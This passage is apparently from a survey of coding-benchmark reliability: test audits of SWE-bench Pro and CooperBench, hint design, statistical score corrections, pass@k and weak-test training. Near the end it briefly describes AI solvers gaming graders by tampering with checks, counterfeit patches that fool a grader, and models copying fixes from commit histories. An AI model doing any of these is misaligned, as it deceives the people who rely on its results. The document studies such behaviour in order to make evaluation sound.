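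They applied the rule to CooperBench, a benchmark in which two agents each add a feature to the same repository and succeed only if both features pass their tests. The YAML case comes from a task for the Python library Outlines. In another task, the prompt calls a parameter `compress`, but the test calls it `compression`. The audit found 38 such problems, which affect 183 of the 652 feature pairs because the same feature appears in several pairs.

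Someone still has to decide whether a prompt supports what its test requires. For example, one prompt allows colons or hyphens as separators, but the test rejects a mixture of the two. Du and colleagues class this as an ambiguity and exclude the affected pairs. They had a stake in such decisions because their own system had passed only 21 of the 183 excluded pairs. The exclusions raised its success rate from about 60% (counting missing verdicts as failures) to 79%, though they applied the same exclusions to the systems they compared it with.

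### The added fields of SWE-bench Pro

The makers of SWE-bench Pro tried to publish the requirements from the start. Their raw material was often thin. One commit message, for example, says only "enable vCard v4.0 contact import (close #1328)". As Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) explain in *SWE-Bench Pro*, people rewrote such material as a full problem statement and added two fields:

- The *requirements* list behaviour that the tests check. If a test looks for an exact log message, a requirement gives that message.
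- The *interface* gives the name, file, inputs and outputs of each function or class that the tests expect. Tasks that need no new or changed interface leave it out.

One task is to make Open Library look up a book in Google Books when Amazon has no record of it. According to the requirements, the program must log a warning and skip the book if Google Books returns more than one result. The interface specifies a function in `scripts/affiliate_server.py` called `fetch_google_book` that takes an ISBN and returns the raw response. Few solvers would choose that name and file without being told.

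But the same interface also lists a class `BaseLookupWorker`, which processes a queue of lookups in the background, and a class `AmazonLookupWorker`, which extends it and handles up to ten books at a time. Deng and colleagues write that the requirements never contain code or leak solutions, but a solver who reads this interface doesn't have to work out how to divide the program into parts, which is a large share of the work in a feature like this.

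Removing both fields cut GPT-5's resolve rate from 25.9% to 8.4% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 22.7% to 8.2%. Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to tests that reject valid solutions with different names or behaviour. That must explain some of the drop, but the solver also loses information about what to build, and the comparison cannot separate the two effects. They acknowledge that real tasks are often underspecified and that performance without the requirements could be worth studying in its own right.

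The added fields did not put an end to overspecified tests, as the audits by OpenAI and by Aggarwal and Hu showed.

### Which names to disclose, and how much about each

*Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) treats such additions as *hints* and splits their design into two decisions. *Selection* means choosing which functions, classes, files and other named items to mention, and *projection* means choosing how much to reveal about each.

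For selection, the researchers propose a rule called DefUse. Write Δcode for what the reference solution adds to the program and Δtests for what the new tests add. The rule selects

(def(Δcode) ∩ use(Δtests)) ∪ (def(Δtests) ∩ use(Δcode))

where def gives the names that a change defines and use gives the names that it uses. In pylint-4551, the reference solution defines `get_annotation` and the test file imports it, so the rule would disclose that name. It would not disclose a helper that only the reference solution itself calls, because a solver can rename or omit such a helper without affecting any test. The second half of the formula covers names that the tests define and the new code must use.

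For projection, the researchers propose revealing only what a function's declaration shows. One SWE-bench Pro task is to give Ansible, a tool for managing computers, a function that picks a suitable locale (a system's language and character settings). The hint gives the function's name and arguments, `get_best_parsable_locale(module, preferences=None)`, and the new file it belongs in, `lib/ansible/module_utils/common/locale.py`. A fuller version, thirteen times as long, also gives the shell command to run (`locale -a`), the locales to prefer and the exception to raise, so it amounts to a plan for writing the function.

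The researchers compared DefUse with broader selection rules on 131 Python tasks from SWE-bench Pro. Every hint contained only the declarations of the selected names.

| Names selected | Average per task | GPT 5.6 Luna | DeepSeek V4 Flash | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 58.8% | 8.4% | 6.1% |
| DefUse | 1.2 | 69.5% | 13.0% | 15.3% |
| Names in both the code change and the test change | 4.8 | 70.2% | 19.8% | 16.0% |
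| All new definitions in the code change | 7.7 | 71.8% | 20.6% | 20.6% |
| Imitation of SWE-bench Pro's selection | 17.2 | 72.5% | 22.1% | 22.1% |

With GPT 5.6 Luna, disclosing 1.2 names per task worked almost as well as disclosing 17.2. The difference is four tasks out of 131, which is well within the noise, since the model attempted each task only once. In two runs without hints, it solved 77 tasks the first time and 85 the second, so the gain from DefUse could be 14 tasks or only 6, depending on which run is the baseline.

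The weaker models lose more under the narrow rule. DeepSeek solved 17 tasks with DefUse and 29 with the broadest selection. The scores alone do not show whether the extra names help these models by outlining the solution, in which case withholding them is right, or by supplying something the tests require.

DefUse selects no names for 65 of the 131 tasks, so its average of 1.2 names per task means about 2.4 names for each of the other 66. The average of 17.2 names comes from an automatic imitation of SWE-bench Pro's human-written fields, so the table does not show how much the real fields disclose or how well models do with them.

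### What a list of names leaves out

*Between Spoilers and Guesswork* argues that DefUse is necessary and sufficient for removing false rejections caused by mismatched names. It reasons that a test can reject a working patch only through the names the test refers to, so hiding any name DefUse selects could cause a false rejection, and hiding any other name could not. DefUse would then be the smallest selection that removes these rejections.

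This is roughly right for names, although the rule does not depend on the prompt and may repeat a name already given there. But the solver may still not know everything the tests require, because tests also check what functions return. In django-16667, the test requires an existing method to return "0-0-0". The code and the test share no new name, so DefUse would disclose nothing and the test would be just as unfair. DefUse would also miss requirements about the wording of an error message, the order of a list or support for YAML.

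The study's results suggest that the missing requirement is often behaviour. A model rated each part of a hint from 0 to 3 for how hard it would be to obtain without the reference solution. Names averaged 1.88, and paragraphs describing behaviour averaged 1.82. The behaviour paragraphs also scored 1.81 for how much of the solution they disclose. Names and signatures scored 0 because the scale defines them, along with locations, as disclosing nothing. This definition is generous, since in the locale example the solver can already tell from `preferences=None` that callers may supply their own list of preferred locales.

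A further experiment used 68 SWE-bench Pro tasks for which DefUse selects at least one name. DeepSeek solved 7 without hints, 20 with declarations and 49 with declarations plus descriptions of behaviour. When another run presented the same kinds of information in a different layout, it solved only 19. The layout of a hint may therefore matter as much as its content, so the increase from 20 to 49 is weak evidence of how much of the solution the descriptions gave away.

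### Repairing SWE-bench Pro task by task

No simple rule determines which values and messages to add to a problem statement, so people have repaired tasks one at a time. *SWE-Bench Pro Verified*, a revised version of SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks, started from 119 tasks with publicly reported problems. According to Aggarwal and Hu, it revised 102 of them, 75 because the tests were too narrow and enforced strings, types, orderings or boundary behaviour that the prompt did not specify.

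Because the revision started from reported problems, it missed those that nobody had reported. Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged 201 (31%) of the 656 public tasks outside that group of 75. Some of these will be false alarms, but the revision seems to have reached only a minority of the overspecified tasks.

Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, reviewed all 731 public tasks, repaired 391 and discarded 89. Most of the repairs fixed the grading setup. Another 119 addressed unstated requirements, usually by briefly stating an exact value, string, ordering or signature that the tests already enforced. In one task, a security scanner called Vuls lists the applications installed on a Mac. If it cannot read an application's name, it should use the name of the application's folder. The agents' code returned `Sample.app`, but the test requires `Sample`, because the reference solution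 removes the `.app` ending. The revised prompt includes this requirement, and all five systems then solved the task, which no system had solved before.

The engineers who made the repairs followed the rule that the prompt must state any behaviour that the reference solution adds and a hidden test checks, but must not describe how the reference solution implements it. If a test checked how the developer had written the code, they discarded the task, because no addition to the prompt could make the test fair without giving away the solution.

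They also removed details that gave away the solution. A prompt for the email program Tutanota included an instruction to update the error handling around a particular call inside the function `decrypt`. The repaired prompt specifies only which error the application should report when decryption fails. In all, 18 repairs removed such leaks. It is evidently hard to agree on what counts as a leak, since 26 of the 45 reported problems that the engineers rejected were claims of leakage.

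Dan and colleagues accepted a repaired prompt only if a second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, wrote a program from it that passed the hidden tests. This is better evidence than a reviewer's opinion, because an engineer who has not seen the tests cannot fill a gap in the prompt from memory. However, the check covers only one engineer's solution, and another reasonable solution might fail. It also cannot detect spoilers, since a prompt containing the entire reference solution would pass.

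### Writing the whole prompt from the tests

The benchmark in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) has 280 chains of tasks from 140 Python projects. In each chain, an agent gets 20 requests in a row on the same codebase. This required thousands of prompts, too many to write by hand, so a language model wrote each one from the developers' new tests, commit messages and linked issues, without seeing the reference solution. Its instructions were to name every function and class that the tests use, describe exactly the behaviour they check, and leave out everything else.

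In the formal model, adding the missing requirements makes the required behaviour B(P) equal to the tested behaviour B(T), as far as the writer succeeds. Overspecified tests stop being overspecified because the prompt now states everything they check. Weak tests no longer count as weak either, but they check no more than before. If the developer's tests miss a case, as in the seaborn task, the prompt will omit it too, and a patch that crashes on it counts as correct. A high score is then weaker evidence that the software would satisfy its users.

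Cuadron and Gupta checked the prompts in two ways. Before the audit, two models tried to solve each task from its prompt, starting from the developers' code. At least one of them solved 78% of the tasks in the final benchmark, so those prompts evidently contained enough information. Neither model solved another 20%, which could mean that the tasks were hard or that the prompts left something out.

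Three models from different companies, GLM-5.2, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, then audited 6,688 prompts. Each model read the prompt, the existing code and the hidden tests, but not the reference solution. It judged whether the prompt described all the behaviour a competent engineer would need to implement to pass the tests, without dictating the internals. A prompt stayed in the benchmark only if all three models accepted exactly the same text. They accepted 74.6% at first and listed 8,539 missing details in the rest. GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 rewrote the disputed prompts, the three models reviewed them again, and the 62 still in dispute were dropped. Rewritten prompts make up 22.7% of the final benchmark.

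The weakness of this audit, which Cuadron and Gupta acknowledge, is that the models that wrote and reviewed the prompts had seen the hidden tests. A reviewer who knows that the test expects `Sample` may find "use the folder's name" clear even if the solver would not. Using three reviewers helps little because all three have seen the tests. A human review of 80 requests is planned, but its results are not yet available.

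In the main evaluation, the ten agents solved tasks with rewritten prompts about as often as tasks with unchanged ones. Their pass rates were also only 0.9 to 3.6 percentage points lower on tasks that neither model had solved in the earlier trial than on tasks that at least one had solved, so most of the prompts for the previously unsolved tasks were probably adequate.

But the same runs exposed faults that the audit had missed. In 14 further chains, a model failed a hidden test when it built on its own code from earlier requests but passed it when it built on the developers' code. The test depended on details of the developers' code that the prompt for an earlier request had not specified. Cuadron and Gupta removed all 14 chains, although the three reviewers had accepted every prompt in them.

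## How test errors change scores and rankings

Fixing tests and prompts reduces false acceptances and false rejections but rarely eliminates them, so a published score reflects both kinds of error as well as the model's real success rate.

### From the true rate to the observed rate

Let p be the share of a model's submissions that are correct, a the chance that a correct submission passes, and b the chance that a wrong one passes. Of all submissions, a share ap are correct and pass, and a share b(1 − p) are wrong and pass, so

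observed pass rate = ap + b(1 − p)

Suppose the tests accept 90% of correct solutions (a = 0.9) and 20% of wrong ones (b = 0.2). A model with a true rate of 60% then scores 0.54 + 0.08 = 62%, and a model with a true rate of 70% scores 0.63 + 0.06 = 69%, so the gap between them shrinks from 10 points to 7. Every gap is multiplied by a − b, here 0.7, because scores can only range from 20%, for a model that is always wrong, to 90%, for one that is always right. At a true rate of two thirds, the wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected solutions cancel out, and the score is correct even though the tests misjudge about 13% of submissions.

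If correct solutions pass the tests more often than incorrect ones, and both pass rates are the same for the two models, the better model still has the higher expected score. But test errors shrink the gap between the models' expected scores, and a smaller gap is harder to distinguish from chance. Detecting a gap of 7 points takes about twice as many tasks as detecting one of 10.

Solving the equation for p gives the inverse formula:

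p = (observed pass rate − b) / (a − b)

This correction turns 62% back into 60%. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, calls it the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper. Epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect medical test.

The formula needs good estimates of a and b because dividing by a − b magnifies any error in them. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied it to a grader whose error rate on one dataset was estimated from three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), the correction reduced a measured difference between two conditions from 11.3 points to 3.2. With only 48 labelled examples per condition, the 95% interval ran from −14.6 to +19.7 points, so the corrected result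 did not show which condition was ahead.

Collecting more labels does not help if the error rates are estimated on submissions unlike those of the model being scored. Suppose half the tasks are easy and a model gets 90% of them right. Their tests pass all correct submissions (a = 1) and 10% of wrong ones (b = 0.1). The other half are hard, the model gets 30% right, and their tests have a = 0.6 and b = 0.3. The model's true rate is 60% and its observed rate is 65%. Averaging over tasks gives a = 0.8 and b = 0.2, and the inverse formula then returns 75%. The formula returns the true 60% if a is averaged over this model's correct submissions, which gives 0.9, and b over its wrong ones, which gives 0.275. A model that solved more of the hard tasks would have a different a and b on the same tests.

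How often wrong programs pass the tests varies widely among real models. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, measured this rate for HumanEval's original tests, using EvalPlus's larger suite to decide which programs were wrong. The rate was 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% for GPT-4o, presumably because stronger models make subtler mistakes.

Such differences can reverse a ranking. Suppose a is 0.9 for two models. The first has a true rate of 60% and b = 0.1, so it scores 58%. The second has a true rate of 55% and b = 0.3, so it scores 63%. Correcting both scores with the average b of 0.2 gives 54% and 61%, which keeps the wrong ranking and widens the gap. Fiedler found a real case when language models graded two other models' answers to biology questions. With shared error rates, the correction favoured the worse model with high confidence. Measuring the error rates separately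 for each model avoids this, but it requires labelled submissions from every model.

### Pass@k

Many papers let a model attempt each problem several times. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k submissions passes. Making exactly k attempts per problem gives a noisy estimate, so Chen and colleagues generated n = 200 programs for each problem, counted the number c that passed, and averaged this quantity over the problems:

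1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs out of n, so the fraction is the chance that k programs drawn at random from the n include none that passed.

Calculating pass@k from the observed pass rate c/n as 1 − (1 − c/n)^k gives a biased estimate. Suppose a model's programs pass half the time and we generate two of them to estimate pass@2, whose true value is 75%. There is a 25% chance that neither program passes, a 50% chance that exactly one does, and a 25% chance that both do. The estimates in these cases are 0%, 75% and 100%, so the average estimate is 62.5%. The formula of Chen and colleagues gives 0%, 100% and 100%, which averages to the correct 75%.

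Calculating pass@k from a model's average success rate over all problems is a worse mistake. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct succeeds in 27% of its attempts at a set of 128 mathematics problems. If every problem were equally hard, the model would solve 96% of them within ten attempts each. The real figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) describes another misuse, in which a script treats the tests of a single submission as separate submissions. A program that passes 4 of its 10 tests then gets a pass@5 of 98%, and one that passes 2 of 5 gets 100%, although both programs failed.

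Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with 100 attempts each (pass@100). A user without the hidden tests cannot tell which of the 100 programs passed, so pass@100 overstates what the user gets. A version of Codex with extra training produced at least one passing program for 77.5% of the problems, but it scored 44.5% when Chen and colleagues submitted only the program to which it assigned the highest probability for each problem.

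Repeated attempts also give wrong programs more chances to pass. If a model never solves a task but the tests accept 5% of its wrong programs, a single attempt has a 5% chance of passing. The chance that at least one of 50 independent attempts passes is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%, so the benchmark would probably count the task as solved.

This depends on how the false acceptances are spread across tasks. If the 5% is an average over 20 tasks, and one task's tests accept every wrong program while the other 19 reject them all, pass@50 on these tasks is still 5%. Real benchmarks fall between this case and an even spread.

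More attempts can also make up for a false rejection, because a differently written correct program may pass. They help much less when a test requires a name that the prompt omits, as with `get_annotation` in pylint-4551, because nearly every correct program fails such a test.

### Sampling until a program passes

Developers can also use tests to choose a program, by generating programs until one passes. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) showed that weak tests limit how much this practice, called *resampling*, can help a cheap model match an expensive one.

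Each attempt at a task passes with probability s = ap + b(1 − p). When a program passes, the chance that it is correct is ap/s, however many attempts failed before it. The chance of ending up with a correct program after at most N attempts is therefore

(ap / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

Suppose the model is right 10% of the time, a is 1 and b is 0.05. After ten attempts there is a 79% chance that at least one program has passed, but only a 55% chance that the developer has a correct one. After 50 attempts a program has almost certainly passed, but the chance that it is correct is 69%, and more attempts won't raise it.

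Stroebl and colleagues measured this limit by using HumanEval's original tests to select programs and EvalPlus's tests to check them. Programs that passed the original tests were wrong more often when they came from weaker models. For several models, even unlimited attempts would have given a lower success rate than a single attempt by GPT-4o. The effect came largely from a subset of problems with poor tests, so a benchmark with better tests would have a higher limit.

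This is consistent with Iyengar's finding that wrong programs from *stronger* models pass more often, because Iyengar's rate is the share of wrong programs that pass, while theirs is the share of passing programs that are wrong. Stronger models' mistakes are harder to catch, but they make far fewer of them. If every correct program passes, 12% of passing programs are wrong for a weak model that is right 10% of the time with b = 0.015, compared with 4% for a strong model that is right 87% of the time with b = 0.31.

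Stroebl and colleagues also gave each correct program a reward of 1 and subtracted a penalty for each wrong program that passed. With a penalty of 4, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four models they plotted, even though attempts carried no penalty. Easy problems tend to get a passing program within a few attempts. The remaining problems are harder, and a program that passes on them is more likely to be wrong. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) found the same pattern in mathematics, where human experts judged more of the accepted answers to be wrong on problems that had needed more attempts.

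False rejections matter most when there are few attempts per task. Iyengar examined attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks, with each patch rated by a language model. With one attempt per task, discarding every patch rated below 0.5 lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the filter discarded correct patches and there were no other attempts to replace them. With four or more attempts, a strict filter was worth using.

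### Audited subsets and ceilings

Audits often report the share of faulty tasks in a selected group rather than in the whole benchmark. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified covered 138 of the 500 tasks and found 82 faulty, which is 59.4% of the audited tasks but only about 16% of the benchmark. Because the audit did not cover the other 362 tasks, its results alone can only place the benchmark's total share of faulty tasks between about 16% and 89%.

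Tasks with weak tests are easier to pass, so many of them are probably among the 362 that o3 passed consistently. Those 362 tasks can be passed, but o3's solutions to them may still be wrong.

Models can pass broken tasks, so OpenAI's estimate that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro is broken does not limit scores to 70%. The top score had already reached 80.3%, or about 587 of the 731 tasks. The agents found 200 broken tasks in their review, which leaves 531, so the top model must have passed at least 56 of the broken ones. If the engineers' count of 249 is right, it must have passed at least 105.

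A model can pass a broken task because the tests are weak, or because it guesses, infers or remembers a detail that strict tests require. It may also find the original fix. The Decoder reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro after some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

The true maximum score depends on how many tasks no solver can pass without already knowing the answer, which is hard to establish. In *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a discussion on LessWrong, someone who had audited the whole set estimates that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable. If 24% were right, the highest possible score would be 76%, so the model that scored 80.3% must have passed some of the supposedly unsolvable tasks.

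### Corrections in opposite directions

Two studies of SWE-bench Verified give corrections for weak tests and for overspecified tests.

| | Weak tests (Yao and colleagues) | Overspecified tests (Aggarwal and Hu) |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions | Two attempts per task by GPT-5.6 Sol | One patch per task from each of the top 30 leaderboard submissions |
| Patches examined | 805 that passed | 2,186 that failed only evaluation tests, on flagged tasks |
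| Effect on scores | 80.5% falls to 74.4% | 33 to 60 more tasks per submission (6.6 to 12 points) |
| Kind of figure | An estimate with an unknown error rate | An upper bound |

Subtracting the first correction and adding the second would give GPT-5.6 Sol a score between 81% and 86%. For a single set of submissions, this kind of sum is valid:

correct submissions = passing submissions − false acceptances + false rejections

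Yao and colleagues examined passing patches from GPT-5.6 Sol, while Aggarwal and Hu examined failing patches from other systems. GPT-5.6 Sol may be better than those systems at guessing what the strict tests require, in which case the tests wrongly reject fewer of its patches. Also, one study's figure is an upper bound and the other's is an estimate, so adding them gives neither a bound nor an estimate.

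The patches that newly pass would also need to be audited, since TestJack never examined them. A combined correction would require checking a random sample of one model's passing and failing patches against the same definition of correctness.

Strengthening or loosening tests can reorder a leaderboard. Aggarwal and Hu note that all of the top 30 submissions change rank under the stronger tests of *SWE-ABS*, compared with 28 of 30 under their own loosened tests. Even the simplest repair, running all of the developers' tests instead of only those in the changed files, lowered the scores of three agents by an average of 4.5 points when Wang and colleagues tried it.

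### Unstable tests and environments

A *flaky* test can pass on one run and fail on the next even though the code has not changed, for example because it depends on timing or a network connection. Tests can also wrongly fail under a different operating system or Python version, and OpenAI lists such tests among the faults of the original SWE-bench.

Even rare random test failures can affect scores when a patch must pass every test. The median SWE-bench task has 51 regression tests. If each failed at random 1% of the time, independently of the others, a correct patch would fail at least one test about 40% of the time. Running the tests repeatedly on the reference solution finds the least reliable tests but often misses those that rarely fail. Twenty runs will almost certainly expose a test that fails 20% of the time, but have an 82% chance of missing one that fails 1% of the time.

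A benchmark that runs each submission several times needs a rule for combining the results. *RoboBugBench* (Tuzikov, 2026) presents a benchmark of 33 bugs in robot navigation software. The harness compiles each patch into the software, drives a simulated robot and checks, for example, whether it reaches its goal without a collision. No two simulations are exactly alike, so the harness runs three and requires all of them to succeed. If a correct patch succeeds in 90% of simulations, it passes all three only 73% of the time.

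Requiring two successes out of three would raise this to 97%, but a wrong patch that succeeds in half of the simulations would then pass 50% of the time instead of 12.5%. As with pass@k, allowing for bad luck also makes wrong submissions more likely to pass.

A model's output also varies between runs. Tuzikov ran one model twice on an early set of 15 tasks, and the verdict changed on six. The model returned only its changes in one run and whole files in the other, so some of the difference may come from the format.

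A fault in the environment can also be stable and affect nearly every result. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, found one in a study that used τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service agents. τ-bench's scoring function runs the reference solution on the database to find the correct final state, and does not undo the changes. This does not affect the benchmark's own software, which does not read the database again. Chen's harness did, so it often graded the reference solution instead of the agent's work. Correcting this reduced the success rate over 4,320 runs from 94.3% to 65.5%. Individual agents' rates fell by 24 to 34 percentage points, and a different agent ranked first.

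### Partial credit

Instead of using the all-or-nothing rule, a benchmark can score the share of tests that a submission passes. A correct submission that fails one bad test out of 20 then scores 95% on the task instead of zero, and models can earn credit for progress on tasks that none of them fully solves.

A submission that achieves nothing can still pass a large share of the tests. On the median SWE-bench task, an empty patch passes 98% of them, because all but one are regression tests. The share also depends on how many tests the test author happened to write for each requirement. Chen and colleagues avoided using the share of tests passed when they evaluated Codex on APPS, noting that it had been used there to reduce noise in results that were otherwise close to zero.

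*RoboBugBench* keeps a strict definition of success but replaces "failed" with more specific outcomes, such as a patch that does not compile, one that runs without fixing the bug, and one that fixes the bug but breaks something else. Harness failures have their own category and do not count against the model, but their number appears next to the score so that nobody can drop inconvenient tasks unnoticed. These categories show two results that a plain success rate would have hidden: of 99 attempts by three Claude models, 66 ran but did not fix the bug, and none fixed the bug while breaking something else.

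### Measuring a grader's errors in both directions

Many audits look for only one kind of error, but interpreting a score requires knowing how often the grader rejects correct patches and how often it accepts wrong ones. Tuzikov estimated both rates by comparing the grader's verdicts with independently assigned labels. The grader rejected one of six correct patches and accepted two of eight wrong ones. An earlier version had rejected 43.8% of correct patches because of a defect in the grader, and this result might have been mistaken for evidence of how hard robots are to repair.

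These samples are tiny. The 95% confidence interval is about 3% to 56% for the false rejections and 7% to 59% for the false acceptances, so the point estimates are too imprecise to correct the scores reliably. Claude Fable 5 repaired 36.4% of the bugs and Claude Sonnet 5 repaired 24.2%. With a = 5/6 and b = 1/4, the inverse formula gives corrected rates of about 19% for Fable and slightly below zero for Sonnet, which is impossible for a repair rate.

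Tuzikov also attacked the grader directly by writing 11 *counterfeit* patches that hide a failure without repairing the bug. In one task, setting a certain parameter to zero while the robot is running makes the program divide by zero. The counterfeit reports success but stores the new value in a variable that nothing reads. This stops the crash, but the user can no longer change the parameter. The grader accepted all 11 counterfeits. It also accepted five correct patches that differed from the reference solutions, but that result alone would not show that the grader works, because a grader that accepts everything would produce it too.

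Some of the missed counterfeits were detectable in data that the grader already had. The grader checks whether each simulation falls within an acceptable range. A statistical test that compared the robot's overall behaviour with its behaviour under the reference solution rejected 4 of the 11 counterfeits and none of the 5 correct patches. A looser version rejected 7 counterfeits but also 1 correct patch. The other counterfeits behaved too much like the reference in everything the grader records, so catching them would require recording more, such as which parameter value the program used.

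The published repair rates are neither upper nor lower bounds, although Tuzikov describes them as bounds, because differences that the grader cannot detect inflate them and the three-run rule deflates them. The benchmark also cannot rank the three models. At the observed level of disagreement between them, showing that a 12-point gap is real would take about 101 tasks, and a 6-point gap would take 410.

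The balance between the two kinds of error varies from one benchmark to another. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), which has coding agents rebuild abandoned software, found 28 defects in its own graders. Of these, 24 caused false rejections and two caused false acceptances, so a team that looked only for weak tests would have missed most of the defects.

### Publishing an audit trail

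Leaderboard readers usually see none of this information. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) describes an engineering director who sees "70% on SWE-bench Verified" in a sales presentation and reorganises a team around the model. The director does not learn that the tests for some tasks require details the prompt omits, or that some of the solutions may have been in the model's training data.

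Ganhotra proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Every published score would come with an account of:

- how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed
- which unstated names and other interface details the tests require
- what the makers did to keep solutions out of training data
- how much uncertainty remains
- a second score on the cleaner part of the benchmark, if there is one

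OpenAI's two audits fall short of this because OpenAI published its conclusions but not its verdict on each task. Other laboratories therefore can't exclude the broken tasks and recalculate their scores, and nobody outside OpenAI can check the disputed tasks. Ganhotra would also apply the rule to companies' internal benchmarks. For example, OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5 reports a score of 73.1% on Expert-SWE without describing the benchmark's tasks or how they were checked.

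The proposal takes little work compared with the audits themselves, but the second score needs careful interpretation. If auditors look mainly at tasks that models fail, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified, they will remove many tasks with overspecified tests and leave most of those with weak tests. Scores on the "clean" part will then be higher, and a larger share of the passes may be wrong. The audit trail makes today's scores easier to interpret, but it also publishes the unstated requirements. Future models could learn them, which could make later scores on the same tasks less reliable.

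An audit trail can also turn a score into a range. Chen describes a method by Gao and Zhou that sorts a benchmark's completed runs by whether their stored records support a success, contradict it, or are insufficient to decide. If P of N runs are supported and U are undecided, the score ranges from P/N to (P + U)/N. With 350 supported and 40 undecided runs out of 500, the score would be 70% to 78%, and a rival system at 74% could not be ranked above or below it.

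## Solvers that adapt to the tests

How often a test suite accepts wrong programs depends partly on which solver writes the programs. Many solvers have adapted to tests, either during training or by running tests while they work. This adaptation favours programs in A(T), the set of programs that pass, whether or not they are also in C, the set of correct programs.

In reinforcement learning, a common way to train coding models, the model writes several programs for a task, those that pass the tests earn a reward, and training makes similar programs more likely. A wrong program that passes earns the same reward as a correct one, so if training triples the share of passing programs on a task, the share of wrong programs that pass triples along with the share of correct ones.

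| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs | 20% | 60% |
| Wrong programs that pass | 5% | 15% |
| Wrong programs that fail | 75% | 25% |
| Share of wrong programs that pass (b) | 6% | 38% |
| Share of passing programs that are wrong | 20% | 20% |

The tests are the same and the model has learned no tricks for passing them, but b is six times as high. Correcting the new score of 75% with the old b would estimate the true rate at 73%, although only 60% of the programs are correct.

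The last row stays at 20% because the numbers of correct and wrong programs that pass grew by the same factor. The percentage rises if wrong programs that pass are easier to find than correct ones. On a task the model cannot solve, wrong programs earn all the reward. The same selection happens within a single task when a solver keeps revising its program until the tests pass, much as it does in repeated sampling.

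### Training on weak tests

*Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 17,861 repository tasks used for training. All had passed the usual check that the tests fail before the reference fix and pass after it. On 5,351 of them (30%), a plausible wrong patch written from the issue alone still earned full reward.

The team strengthened the tests for most of these tasks and trained two copies of a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on the same 4,889 tasks, one with the original tests and the other with the stronger ones. After 250 training steps, all eight of the first copy's attempts had passed on 40.9% of its tasks, compared with 29.0% for the second copy. But the second copy did better on SWE-bench Verified in every comparison. It reached 59.1% after 200 steps, while the first copy's best score in 350 steps was 55.5%.

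Liu and colleagues conclude that many of the first copy's successes were false. Some of the new tests may also have been too strict, but that would not explain why the second copy did better on other tasks. The researchers ran most comparisons only once, so the size of the second copy's advantage is uncertain.

A similar experiment found almost no effect on ability. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 MBPP problems, using either the original tests or about a hundred generated tests per problem. After 400 steps, the two versions' scores on other problems differed by 0.2 percentage points. The experiment could rule out a disadvantage of more than 0.75 points from training with the original tests.

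About 15% of the programs rewarded under the weak tests failed the generated tests, and nearly half of these were judged actually wrong in an audit. The rest had other explanations, such as faults in the generated tests. The 15% share did not grow during training, and the untrained model already made the same kinds of mistake. Zhang concludes that training selected existing errors and did not teach the model to exploit the tests. This matches the last row of the table above.

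The two results are compatible. All the tasks in the first experiment had weak tests, while 77 of the 250 problems in the second did, and changing a repository allows more partial solutions than writing a short function. Zhang also makes no claim about larger models or longer training.

### Omission, fitting and gaming

A program that doesn't do the task can still pass the tests, for quite different reasons. One is the *omission* of untested behaviour. Suppose the prompt for the second-largest problem requires the function to return `None` if a list has fewer than two distinct values, but no test checks this. A solver that overlooks the rule can write `sorted(set(xs))[-2]` and pass.

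Now suppose the solver can run the tests, and every test uses a list with exactly three distinct values. The solver tries programs until `sorted(set(xs))[1]` passes, which returns the second-smallest distinct value. It has *fitted* the visible tests, because they determined which program it kept. *Gaming* the grader means passing in a way that the solver has reason to know is not a solution, such as tampering with the check.

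A good hidden test would reject all of these programs, so a failure does not show which of the three happened. To tell omission from fitting, we can check whether the fault also appears when the solver has no access to the tests, since a solver that never saw any results cannot have fitted its program to them. To show gaming, we need evidence of what the solver knew or did, such as an explicit instruction it broke or a record of its actions.

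### Features that work only one at a time

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) compares agents' results on visible and hidden tests across 30 large programming tasks. The reference solutions range from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. An agent receives a specification and an average of 59 visible tests, which it can run any number of times. Another 93 tests, on average, stay hidden. The visible tests mostly check one feature at a time, while the hidden ones combine features in ways the specification already requires.

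In one task, the agent has to build an SQL database. The visible tests check separately whether the database can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups, while a hidden test might combine all three in one query. Agents often wrote separate code for each feature, so the grouping code could not find columns that came from a joined table. One such database passed all the visible tests but 35% of the hidden ones.

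Nearly all agents passed almost every visible test, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. The gap between the two scores tended to be larger for larger programs. The 90th percentile of the gap, which describes the worst runs rather than typical ones, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code size. Size explains only part of the variation (R² = 0.21).

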